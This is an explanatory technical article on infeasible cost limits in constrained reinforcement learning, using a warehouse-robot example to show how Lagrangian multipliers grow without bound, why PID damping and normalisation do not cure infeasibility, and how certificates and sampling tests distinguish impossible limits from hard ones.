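# Cost limits that cannot be met in constrained reinforcement learning, and the effects of loosening them

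## What is a cost limit, and when can no policy meet it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns each action a probability in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, called the cost, and a limit on the total cost the policy may incur on average. The cost might measure collisions, energy use, or motor wear.

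Designers often set the cost limit before anyone knows what the environment allows, and sometimes every policy exceeds it. The standard training method then keeps increasing its penalty on cost without ever meeting the limit. A common response is to raise the limit, or weaken the penalty, until training succeeds. Whether that response is sound depends on why no policy could meet the original limit and on how the agent uses the extra cost it is allowed.

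### The problem, and a warehouse robot

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, and the standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. A CMDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions. Each cost function comes with a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. Both totals usually carry a discount factor γ, a number just below 1 that shrinks the contribution of each later step. The problem is then:

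maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the feasible set contains all such policies. With several limits, a feasible policy has to satisfy every one of them. (Many papers turn the constraint the other way up, as a utility that must stay above a threshold. A change of sign converts one form into the other.)

Suppose a warehouse robot makes a single choice on each run. It can idle, which earns reward 0 and costs 2 because the parked robot blocks an aisle. It can go carefully, for reward 4 and cost 3, or go direct, for reward 10 and cost 9. It can also randomise among the three. The designer assumed idling was harmless and set the limit at 1. This is the nominal limit, meaning the limit before anyone loosens it. No policy meets it, because every action costs at least 2, and so does every mixture.

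Because the limit applies to average cost, it allows very costly events as long as they are rare enough, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Under a limit of 5, the robot may go direct on a third of its runs and carefully on the rest. Its average cost is then exactly 5, although one run in three costs 9. If the limit equals the lowest possible cost of a run, the constraint becomes a hard one that every run must meet. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier work commonly took that lowest cost to be zero. In an environment with any randomness, this makes it easy to set a limit that no policy can meet. For example, if people sometimes step in front of the robot whatever it does, every policy has an expected collision count above zero, even though many runs will have no collisions.

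### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Most training methods fold the inequality into the objective. They maximise the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays its reward minus λ times its cost, so λ works as a price per unit of cost. For the robot, idling is worth −2λ, going carefully 4 − 3λ and going direct 10 − 9λ, leaving aside the constant λd that all three share. Direct wins while λ is below 1, careful between 1 and 4, and idle above 4.

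Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it during training with the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises in proportion to the measured violation and falls when the policy's cost is below the limit. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gave an early deep-learning version, which updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. The scheme makes sense if some finite multiplier brings the policy's cost under the limit. At the nominal limit of 1, even the idle robot leaves a violation of 1, so the multiplier never stops rising.

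### The reward–cost frontier

A standard change of variables helps explain why a single penalty weight on cost should be enough to enforce a limit. This is hard to see in terms of the policy itself, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent is in state s and takes action a. The expected total cost is then the sum of c(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all state-action pairs, which is linear in ρ. The expected total reward is linear in ρ for the same reason.

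A table of frequencies has to be consistent with the way the environment moves. For every state s′ it must satisfy a flow equation, in which β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving there from s under action a:

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a).

In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. Every policy's ρ satisfies these equations, and any non-negative ρ that satisfies them belongs to some policy (*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, 2023). A CMDP with few states is therefore a linear programme that standard software can solve exactly. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write out the full programme and recover the policy from its solution by setting the probability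 of action a in state s to ρ(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

Now let the limit vary and plot the highest achievable reward at each value of d. The curve is the reward–cost frontier. For the robot it has four stretches:

| Cost limit d | Best policy | Highest reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | none exists | none | none |
| 2 to 3 | mix of idle and careful | 4(d − 2) | 4 |
| 3 to 9 | mix of careful and direct | d + 1 | 1 |
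| above 9 | direct | 10 | 0 |

In every CMDP, the slope never increases as the limit rises, so the curve is concave. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this by averaging the frequency tables of the best policies at two limits. The set of valid tables is convex, so some policy has the averaged table. Its cost is no higher than the average of the two limits, and its reward is exactly the average of the two rewards. The frontier at the midpoint of the two limits is therefore at least as high as the average reward.

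The slope is the optimal multiplier. For a limit between 2 and 3, the multiplier must make idle and careful tie, so it is 4, the reward the robot gains for each extra unit of permitted cost. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state the general result with subgradients, which also covers corners such as d = 3, where any multiplier from 1 to 4 is optimal. If the multiplier settles during training, it therefore measures the marginal reward lost to the limit.

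Measured frontiers are less regular than theoretical ones. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) traced frontiers for eight tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots with safety costs. For each task they trained policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds per multiplier, and plotted average return against average cost near the end of training. In one navigation task the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, roughly as the theory suggests. In another the slope hardly changes. The curve for a hopping robot under a speed constraint is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again, but an exact frontier can't become steeper again as cost rises. Most likely, some of the trained policies fall short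 of the best ones, or noise between seeds distorted the curve (Spoor and colleagues attribute another oddity in the same task to smoothing across highly variable seeds). Either way, a measured frontier is an estimate of what training reached, and the lowest cost on it may not be the lowest possible.

### The minimum achievable cost and the Slater margin

The left-hand end of the frontier is the minimum achievable cost, which is the lowest expected cost of any policy, regardless of reward. For the robot, it is 2. A single limit below this minimum is infeasible. An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy, but a constrained one may have none. Ding and colleagues assign the infeasible case an optimal value of minus infinity.

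Most convergence proofs require more than feasibility. They assume Slater's condition, under which at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) quantifies this condition. It takes each feasible policy's smallest gap to any limit, and the largest of these gaps is the Slater margin. If the definition covers all policies, not just feasible ones, the margin is negative exactly when the limits are infeasible. The robot's margin is then d − 2, which is 3 at a limit of 5 and −1 at the nominal limit.

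A small margin makes trouble well before it reaches zero, and the reason takes only a line of algebra. Suppose some policy π̄ stays ζ below the limit. Under Slater's condition strong duality holds, meaning that at the optimal multiplier λ* the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best feasible reward J_R*. That maximum is at least the value of π̄, which is J_R(π̄) + λ*ζ. Hence

λ* ≤ (J_R* − J_R(π̄)) / ζ.

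For the robot at a limit of 2.5, the idle policy has a margin of ζ = 0.5 and the best reward is 2, so the bound on the multiplier is 4, which happens to be exact. At a limit of 2, the margin is zero. The problem still has a solution (idle always), but every multiplier from 4 upwards is optimal, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. The number of samples that Buckley and colleagues need to guarantee no violation at all also depends on the margin. It grows with the inverse square, so halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. If the designer accepts a small violation, their sample bound no longer depends on the margin. They add that the margin is hard to estimate in practice, though any positive lower bound on it is enough.

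### Four kinds of infeasible limit

No policy of any kind can meet the nominal limit of 1, so more training, a larger network or a better algorithm won't help. The only fix is to change the limit, the definition of the cost, or the warehouse itself, perhaps by adding a bay where an idle robot blocks nobody.

Sometimes a feasible policy exists but lies outside the class that the designer is training. Suppose the software forces the robot to try each action at least 5 per cent of the time, so that it keeps exploring. The lowest-cost policy it can follow idles on 90 per cent of runs and costs 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 9 = 2.4. It therefore cannot meet a limit of 2.2, although a robot that always idled would. Neural networks also restrict the class, but for a flexible network the restriction can be slight. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can imitate any policy to within ε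 in every state, its normalised state–action frequencies differ from the original's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. A feasible policy whose cost is far enough below the limit therefore has a feasible imitation. A policy right at the limit may not have one, and the guarantee weakens as γ approaches 1 because small errors accumulate for longer.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose the robot's cost limit stays at 2.5, but its expected reward must also be at least 3, so that it moves some goods. Idling meets the cost limit and going carefully meets the reward requirement, but no policy meets both, because the lowest expected cost for a reward of 3 is 2.75. The best compromise has cost 2.7 and reward 2.8, which misses each requirement by 0.2, so the Slater margin is −0.2. Rescaling either quantity would change that figure but not its sign. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*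 (2026) has the same structure for policies that decide whom to treat. An admissible policy exists only if the cap on spending and the minimum share of people treated can be met together. Checking each limit separately would miss such conflicts, and the risk of one grows as a designer adds limits.

Whether a limit is feasible also depends on where runs start. Suppose that half of the robot's runs begin in a charging bay, where idling costs 0, and half in the aisle, where it still costs 2. A limit of 1 is feasible from the bay and infeasible from the aisle. A robot that always idles has an average cost of exactly 1, so the CMDP as a whole counts as feasible even though every aisle run breaks the limit. Tercan and Ozay define the set of starting distributions for which some policy meets the limits and show that it is convex. In this example, the set contains every mixture with at most half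 of the runs starting in the aisle. They also stress that, unlike in ordinary decision problems, there may be no single policy that is optimal for all starting distributions, so a policy that works well for one distribution can be unsuitable for another. A statewise constraint instead requires the policy to meet the limit from each starting state separately. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) gives every starting state its own multiplier and proves, under its assumptions, that the resulting policy is feasible from every state whose multiplier is finite.

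### When training misses a feasible policy

A training run that ends above its cost limit doesn't prove that the limit can't be met. The class of policies being trained may include one that meets the limit from every starting state, and the algorithm may have failed to find it.

Gradient methods can fail to meet a limit because they improve a policy in small steps and can get stuck where no small step lowers the cost further, even though a very different policy would have a much lower cost. The convergence proof by Tessler and colleagues rules this out by assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. Their example is a robot with a torque limit, which it can always meet by applying no torque. The assumption is reasonable if gradient steps lead to such a policy from any starting point, but nobody can verify it in general for a large network.

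Another way is to oscillate. Give the warehouse robot a limit of 5, which it can easily meet, and a step size of 0.1. Starting from λ = 0, the robot uses the direct policy, exceeds the limit by 4, and the multiplier rises by 0.4 per update until it passes 1. The robot then switches to the careful policy, which is 2 under the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update until the robot switches back. In the long run it uses the direct policy, which costs 9, on one update in three. The average over all these policies has cost 5 and reward 6, which is optimal for that limit, but no single policy is optimal. Holding the multiplier at exactly 1 wouldn't fix this, because the two policies then tie and the Lagrangian doesn't determine the proportion in which to mix them.

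Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show that a widely used method also keeps oscillating in a feasible problem with one state and two actions. The classical guarantees cover only the average policy. To use it, an engineer has to store every policy from training and draw one at random, and the one drawn may break the limit badly. They make the final policy itself converge by adding a bonus for randomness and a small penalty on the multiplier, but they still assume a positive Slater margin.

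Some published results make a feasible limit look infeasible. In the 2018 experiments of Tessler and colleagues, a simulated running robot had to keep its average torque under 25 per cent. Their method finished at 26.7 per cent, while a fixed penalty brought the same robot down to about 14 per cent, though it then earned essentially no reward. More recently, Spoor and colleagues ran three multiplier schemes on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. All three finished above the limit on average, two by about half a unit and the third by nearly six. But two of the three finished below 10 on the same task when the limit was 10, so the limit of 25 was feasible.

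## What does a Lagrangian learner do when the limit cannot be met?

When no policy can meet the limit, the dual update has nowhere to settle. Suppose every policy exceeds the limit by at least g, where g is positive. With a single limit, g is the minimum achievable cost minus d, which is the Slater margin with its sign reversed. Whichever policy the learner is following, its violation is at least g, so each dual update adds at least ηg to the multiplier. After K updates,

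λ_K ≥ λ_0 + ηgK.

The multiplier therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of updates, regardless of the reward, the network or the quality of training. Better training can slow the growth only to ηg per update, the rate when the policy's cost is as low as possible.

In practice the learner estimates cost from a few noisy episodes, but this changes the multiplier's behavior little. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents inside a learned simulator and sets the multiplier from costs measured in the real environment. It proves that the average measured violation over K updates is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK), where λ is the multiplier and η is its step size. So if the measured violation averages g, the multiplier has risen by at least ηgK.

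A positive Slater margin bounds both the optimal multiplier and the multiplier during training. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) proves the training bound for the average dual update, and the bound doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Once the multiplier times the margin exceeds the range of achievable rewards, the best policy for that multiplier is inside the limit, and the next update lowers the multiplier. For the warehouse robot at a limit of 6, the margin is 4 and rewards range from 0 to 10, so the multiplier can't rise from any value above 2.5. At a limit of 1, the margin is negative and the multiplier has no upper bound.

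As the multiplier λ grows, reward has less effect on which policy is best. Let R be the range of achievable rewards. The policy that maximises J_R − λJ_C must score at least as well as a minimum-cost policy, and extra reward can add at most R to its score. Its cost is therefore within R/λ of the minimum. Eventually, reward affects only the choice between policies with the same cost.

### The robot at a limit of 1

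The step size η is 0.1, the multiplier starts at 0, and the robot switches to the best policy for the current multiplier after every update. If two policies tie, it takes the one with the lower cost.

| Updates | Policy | Violation | Rise in λ per update | λ at the end | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | direct | 8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 3 to 14 | careful | 2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 15 to 100 | idle | 1 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 0 |

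From update 15 onwards, the robot idles, earning no reward and still breaking the limit. Switching from careful to idle lowers cost by one unit and reward by four. Nobody decided whether that trade was worthwhile. The robot switched because accumulated violations had pushed the multiplier above 4.

A smaller step size delays the collapse. With η = 0.001, the robot goes direct for 125 updates and is still going carefully after 1,000, earning a reward of 4 at three times the permitted cost. An engineer who stopped training there could easily think the limit was difficult to meet rather than impossible. A smaller g also delays the collapse. A limit of 1.9 is just as impossible as a limit of 1, but the idle robot misses it by only 0.1, so with η = 0.1 the multiplier is 4.8 after 100 updates.

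Shmueli and Shperberg saw the multiplier climb slowly in this way when they trained agents to fight battles in the game StarCraft, with lost units as the cost and a limit of zero. In the two scenarios they plot, the multiplier rose in a straight line and was still below 1 after 100,000 interactions. Because they put reward and cost on a common scale, cost still had less weight than reward at that point. Casualties fell but stayed above the limit, and those runs don't show whether a casualty-free policy exists. When Shmueli and Shperberg weighted cost five times as heavily as reward, the agents behaved roughly like the idle robot, avoiding combat and winning no battles.

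A limit of zero causes problems even when some policy can meet it. Cost can't be negative, so it can never fall below the limit, and the multiplier never comes down. The multiplier stops rising only if training finds a policy with no cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that under such limits, Lagrangian methods often produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious ones when it is large.

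The learner behaves differently when limits conflict, because each limit can be met by itself. In the earlier case of a cost limit of 2.5 and a minimum reward of 3, neither violation is always positive, but a weighted sum of the two is. With a weight of 0.8 on the cost violation and 0.2 on the reward shortfall, the sum is 0.2 for idling, 0.2 for going carefully and 3.8 for going direct. The same weighted sum of the two multipliers therefore grows by at least 0.2η at every update. In the long run both multipliers climb, and the robot alternates between idling and going carefully rather than settling into permanent idling. Its average cost is about 2.74 and its average reward about 2.94, so it misses both requirements.

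*Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (2021) proves a sharper result about a related algorithm for linear programmes, which include small CMDPs. When the constraints are infeasible, the multipliers diverge along a fixed direction, and that direction proves that the constraints are infeasible, much as the weights 0.8 and 0.2 do here.

### Oscillation at a limit of 6

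At a feasible limit of 6, the robot oscillates much as it did at a limit of 5. The multiplier climbs to 1.2 and then alternates indefinitely between 1.2, where the robot goes carefully, and 0.9, where it goes direct. Over each cycle, the average cost is 6 and the average reward is 7.

A cost that keeps swinging across the limit therefore suggests, if anything, that the limit can be met, because under an impossible limit the expected cost never gets below the limit.

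Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the swings with control theory. A controller adjusts an input, such as the power to a heater, to keep a measurement near a target. Here the input is the multiplier and the measurement is the policy's cost. The dual update adds each violation to a running total, a method engineers call integral control. The total peaks when the cost has just fallen back to the limit, so the penalty is strongest just as the violation has ended, and the cost keeps falling. The multiplier therefore lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, and Stooke and colleagues observed this lag in their training runs.

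Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current violation J_C − d, I is the running total of violations (reset to zero whenever it would go negative), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The engineer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is essentially the ordinary dual update with K_I as its step size. The proportional term lowers the penalty as soon as the cost starts to fall, before the running total does. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing towards the limit, before any violation.

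On Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium, Stooke and colleagues found that under the ordinary update, the cost swung up and down or overshot the limit and settled slowly in most environments. In a task with a four-legged robot, proportional control removed the swings at four cost limits from 50 to 200, and the reward stayed good. Raising the integral gain alone also smoothed the cost, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the reward fell.

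Later comparisons are less favourable to PID methods. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that overly large proportional or derivative gains themselves cause oscillation. In one car task in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the average cost was about 35 with a derivative gain of 1 and about 121 with a gain of 0.001. That paper proposes a competing controller, so there was less incentive to tune PID well, but the sensitivity to the gain is large.

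### Why damping cannot cure infeasibility

Even a perfectly tuned PID controller fails at an impossible limit. Stooke and colleagues' own analysis helps to show why. Let x be the policy's parameters and h(x) the violation. With a proportional term of strength β and an integral term of strength α, gradual training follows

ẍ + (A + β∇h∇hᵀ)ẋ + αh(x)∇h = 0,

where each dot is a rate of change, ∇h is the direction in which the violation rises fastest, and the matrix A comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. (They derive it for a constraint that must hold with equality and say that standard techniques extend it to limits.) This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The proportional term adds friction, which is why the swings die down. But friction acts only while the policy is changing. Under an impossible limit the policy approaches the minimum achievable cost, where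 ∇h is zero and h equals g. Nothing pushes the policy any further, and the multiplier goes on rising at the rate αg.

The same thing happens to the idle robot under the discrete rule. Its violation is always 1 and its cost has stopped changing, so the proportional term is constant and the derivative term is zero. The running total grows by 1 at every update, so the multiplier grows by K_I.

Dropping the integral term would stop the growth, but the controller then couldn't fully enforce a feasible limit. At a limit of 2.5, the robot needs a multiplier of 4. A purely proportional controller with K_P = 10 produces that multiplier only while the violation is 0.4, so to hold it there, the robot's average cost would have to stay at 2.9. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term because it lets the multiplier stay positive when the violation is zero. The same property makes the multiplier grow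 forever when the violation can't reach zero.

Some modifications lose this property as an unstated side effect. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral term shoots up when the limit is very tight and the initial policy is unsafe, and therefore replaces the running total with a weighted average of past violations. For the idle robot, that average would settle at 1 and the multiplier would stop rising. But under a feasible limit, the average fades to zero once the violation does, and the penalty fades with it, so the policy drifts back over the limit. The small penalty on the multiplier that Lu and colleagues use to make the final policy converge has a similar effect. With a penalty of strength μ, a positive multiplier λ settles where the violation equals μλ. Both changes keep the multiplier finite by loosening the limit,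 as an explicit cap on the multiplier does.

When an integral term keeps accumulating while the system can't respond, control engineers call it windup. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes the standard case, in which an actuator such as a valve is already fully open and the controller's running total keeps growing without slowing. The robot's multiplier behaves the same way once the robot is idling.

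Windup causes harm later, when the limit becomes reachable. Suppose the designer notices the idle robot after 100 updates and raises the limit to 5. The multiplier is at 12.6 and falls by 0.3 per update, so the robot idles for another 29 updates under a limit that allows it to do much more. It then goes carefully for 15 updates before it tries the direct policy again. Recovery takes longer if the limit was impossible to meet for longer. After 1,000 updates at a limit of 1, the robot would need 329 more updates to stop idling.

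Anti-windup schemes feed the gap between the requested signal and the achievable one back into the running total. *SPPID* (2026) uses such a scheme in a multiplier update to stop the running total from drifting far below zero when a constraint is slack, so that the penalty can return quickly. A version for impossible limits, where the total grows too large instead, would require choosing a cap at which the multiplier counts as saturated.

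### An impossible limit in a neural network

The robot in the example always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, so at worst it idles. A neural network can do worse. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using Arena, a navigation task in which an agent has to reach a goal. To imitate a limit that takes a long time to learn to meet, they required the agent never to touch the ground, which is impossible, for 7.5 million steps, then replaced this with a feasible requirement for the last 2.5 million.

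With the ordinary update, the multiplier grew without bound. The loss of the critic, the network that estimates future reward and cost, also diverged, and the agent's performance collapsed. Roy and colleagues attribute this to step size. The multiplier scales the cost part of the policy update, so a huge multiplier causes huge policy changes that make learning unstable.

Their fix replaces the raw multipliers with weights that add up to 1. Each constraint k has an adjustable parameter z_k, and a fixed a_0 stands for the reward. The weights come from a softmax:

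λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ_j exp(z_j)),

and the reward gets whatever is left, λ_0 = 1 − Σ_k λ_k. The policy update is now a weighted average of the reward gradient and the cost gradients, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. In the same experiment, the normalised multiplier and the critic loss stayed bounded.

Normalisation bounds the size of the update but not the ratio between the weights. Dividing λ_k by λ_0 cancels the denominators and leaves exp(z_k − a_0), which grows without limit as z_k does. This ratio is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of cost, and it alone determines which policy is best. In the robot example, where the ratio is 12.6, normalisation gives cost a weight of about 0.93 and reward about 0.07. The robot still idles, because dividing every policy's score by 13.6 doesn't change the order of the policies.

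Normalisation doesn't make the ratio grow more slowly in the end. When the ratio is large, the softmax flattens out, so a gradient step on z for the idle robot is about ηg divided by the ratio. But the ratio grows exponentially in z, so the two effects cancel and it still rises by about ηg per update. Normalisation therefore stabilises training without loosening the limit.

Stooke and colleagues had used an equivalent rescaling two years earlier. They divide the whole Lagrangian by 1 + λ when updating the policy, both for the ordinary Lagrangian method and for PID. With one constraint, this gives the same weights as Roy and colleagues' softmax for the same λ. The collapse in the Arena experiment is therefore a fault of one common implementation, and an engineer can fix it with one line of code. The agent still loses reward after the fix, and the problem may be harder to notice, since a stable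 run that gets no reward looks healthier than one whose losses explode. Roy and colleagues observe that normalisation leaves little weight on the main task while the agent is looking for a feasible policy. They met this difficulty again when they imposed five constraints at once.

### Divergence from a faulty cost model

A multiplier can also diverge under a limit that is easy to meet. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, so always choosing it meets the limit. The unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. But the policy learns from a simulator whose training data happened to contain no examples of the costly event. The simulator predicts the rewards correctly but predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

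In the simulator, the unsafe action is worth 1 and the safe action 0 whatever the multiplier is, because the simulated cost it multiplies is always zero. The policy therefore picks the unsafe action. The real environment returns a cost of 1, the multiplier rises by η, and the policy picks the unsafe action again. The upper bound on the multiplier for feasible limits doesn't apply, because its proof assumes that the policy is close to the best one for the true cost.

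The multiplier would also climb forever at a limit of 0.5, by 0.5η per update, even though the safe action would meet that limit with room to spare. Setting the multiplier from the simulator's predicted cost wouldn't help. The prediction is 0, so the multiplier would never rise and training would appear to have met the limit. Measured costs show the violation, but the policy can't learn from them which action to avoid.

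The multiplier rises in a straight line in this problem, as it does for the idle robot. But the robot has given up all its reward and cannot reduce its cost further, while this learner collects the full reward and could bring its cost to zero by changing one action.

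## How can one tell an impossible limit from a hard one?

A single policy that stays under a limit proves that the limit is feasible. Proving a limit infeasible requires ruling out every policy, including those that training never reached. If the environment is small and the designer knows exactly how it behaves, a computer can prove whether the limit is feasible. In deep reinforcement learning, it is usually only possible to prove that a limit is feasible, not that it is infeasible.

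### Certificates in a known CMDP

In a small CMDP, a linear programme gives the minimum achievable cost. It minimises the sum of c(s, a)ρ(s, a) over the state–action frequencies ρ that satisfy the flow equations, without using the reward. If the minimum is above d, the limit is infeasible.

With several limits, the programme looks for one table of frequencies that satisfies them all. If no such table exists, Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that a short proof of this does. The proof consists of a weight z_i ≥ 0 for each limit d_i and a number x(s) for each state, such that

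x(s) ≤ Σ_i z_i c_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) for every state s and action a, and

Σ_s β(s) x(s) > Σ_i z_i d_i.

The first condition makes x(s) a lower bound on the weighted cost of any policy that starts in s. The second condition puts the average of this bound over the starting states above the weighted sum of the limits. A policy that met every limit would have a weighted cost no higher than that sum, so no policy meets them all.

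For the robot with a cost limit of 2.5 and a minimum reward of 3, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. With these weights, every policy has a weighted violation of at least 0.2. Anyone can check this bound by hand, without trusting the software that found the weights.

Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) want that independence because the programs that verify probabilistic systems contain bugs themselves. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, they derive certificates of this kind for limits on long-run averages and on the probability of reaching given states. Their algorithm first looks for a suitable table of frequencies, which also yields a policy. If there is none, it computes the weights that prove a conflict. Linear programming finds either certificate in polynomial time. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in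 Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) extend the method to requirements on endless behaviour, such as that a server answer every request with probability above 0.9 and fail with probability below 0.01.

In Lagrangian training, the drift of the multipliers suggests the weights for such a certificate. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* shows that in a linear programme this drift itself proves that the constraints cannot be met. But nothing in neural network training provides x, the lower bound on every policy's weighted cost. The critic estimates only the current policy's cost.

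A certificate also applies only to the model it was computed from, so if an engineer estimated the transition probabilities from data, the proof holds only for those estimates. *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty* (2026) leaves part of the model uncertain. Before planning, it computes the region in which a robot can keep within a limited resource and discards every action that leaves it. Even if all the robot's targets lie inside this region, there may be no strategy that is certain to reach them, because the uncertain part of the environment can still block the robot.

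### Testing an unknown environment by sampling

Without a model, the designer has to rely on trials. In *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback*, Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues (2024) study this for one-step problems like the robot's, where each trial returns a noisy score for every constraint. They observe that all existing methods for such constrained problems assume the constraints are feasible. Their test keeps choosing actions to make the worst score as high as possible, so the average score approaches the Slater margin. It stops once the statistical bounds on the margin exclude zero, and the margin's sign then shows whether the constraints can be met. The number of trials grows with the inverse square of the margin, and the researchers prove that no reliable test can avoid this.

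Proving that a limit is infeasible tends to take more trials than proving that one is feasible. Gangrade and colleagues cite earlier results for a finite list of actions and very small error rates. The number of trials needed to confirm a feasible limit depends only on the gap between the limit and the cost of the best action. For an infeasible limit, the number depends on the sum of 1/gap² over all actions, because the tester has to rule out each one. For the robot at a limit of 1, the gaps are 1, 2 and 8, and the sum is about 1.27. At a limit of 1.9 the sum is about 101, so proving infeasibility takes roughly 80 times as many trials. With a thousand more places to idle, each with a cost of 2, the sum at that limit would be about 100,000. A single place with a cost of 2 would still be enough to prove that a limit of 2.1 is feasible.

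Buckley and colleagues' guarantee for problems with many steps has the same inverse-square scaling. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a broad class of algorithms for long-run average rewards can't avoid this scaling either. A barely feasible limit can therefore look impossible for a very long time.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) covers the borderline case, in which some policy meets the limits but none stays strictly inside them. If the constraints are stochastic, the algorithm's total violation over T episodes grows only about as fast as √T. This guarantee can be used to test for infeasibility. If the bound is C√T, a total violation above it shows, up to a small chance of error, that the limit is infeasible. Under an infeasible limit, the total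 violation is at least gT, where g is the smallest possible violation per episode, so it exceeds the bound once T exceeds (C/g)². But C depends on the size of the problem, and the proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

### Training on cost alone

For a large network, the simplest test is to drop the reward and train the agent only to minimise cost. Under the definitions in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), the lowest-cost policy attains the Slater margin when there is a single limit. A cost-only run therefore estimates the margin directly, without waiting for a multiplier to grow large enough to outweigh the reward.

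If the run ends with a policy under the limit, the engineer can confirm the result by measuring that policy on fresh episodes. The episodes used to pick the best policy are unsuitable because it may have been picked for lucky results on them. Suppose the cost of an episode lies between 0 and 100 and the fresh average is 22, against a limit of 25. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then requires about 1,660 episodes for 95 per cent confidence that the expected cost is below 25. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same inequality for several limits at once. Its method runs a policy assumed to be strictly inside all of them until the measured costs confirm this.

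If the run ends above the limit, the result is only an upper bound on the minimum achievable cost. The agent may have stopped at a local minimum, or forced exploration may have raised its cost, as it did when the robot had to try each action on 5 per cent of runs. A second run with a different seed or network may reach a lower cost, but even repeated failures don't establish a lower bound.

Sometimes one can work out the lower bound on cost from knowledge of the environment, without a training run. For example, the Arena agent of Roy and colleagues couldn't stay off the ground forever. Likewise, a warehouse manager could count how often people step in front of a robot too late for it to stop. If that happens twice a day whatever the robot does, a limit of one collision a day is impossible to meet.

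A limit that passes the test may still not be useful. The robot meets a limit of 2 by idling forever, so a designer who also needs a minimum reward has to test whether a single policy can meet both requirements.

### What a climbing multiplier shows

While the multiplier is above zero, its slope gives the same information as the cost curve. If the multiplier climbs steadily, the policies tried so far have exceeded the limit by a steady amount. The limit may be impossible, but the agent may also need another five million steps to find a feasible policy, or the cost model may be faulty, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's example.

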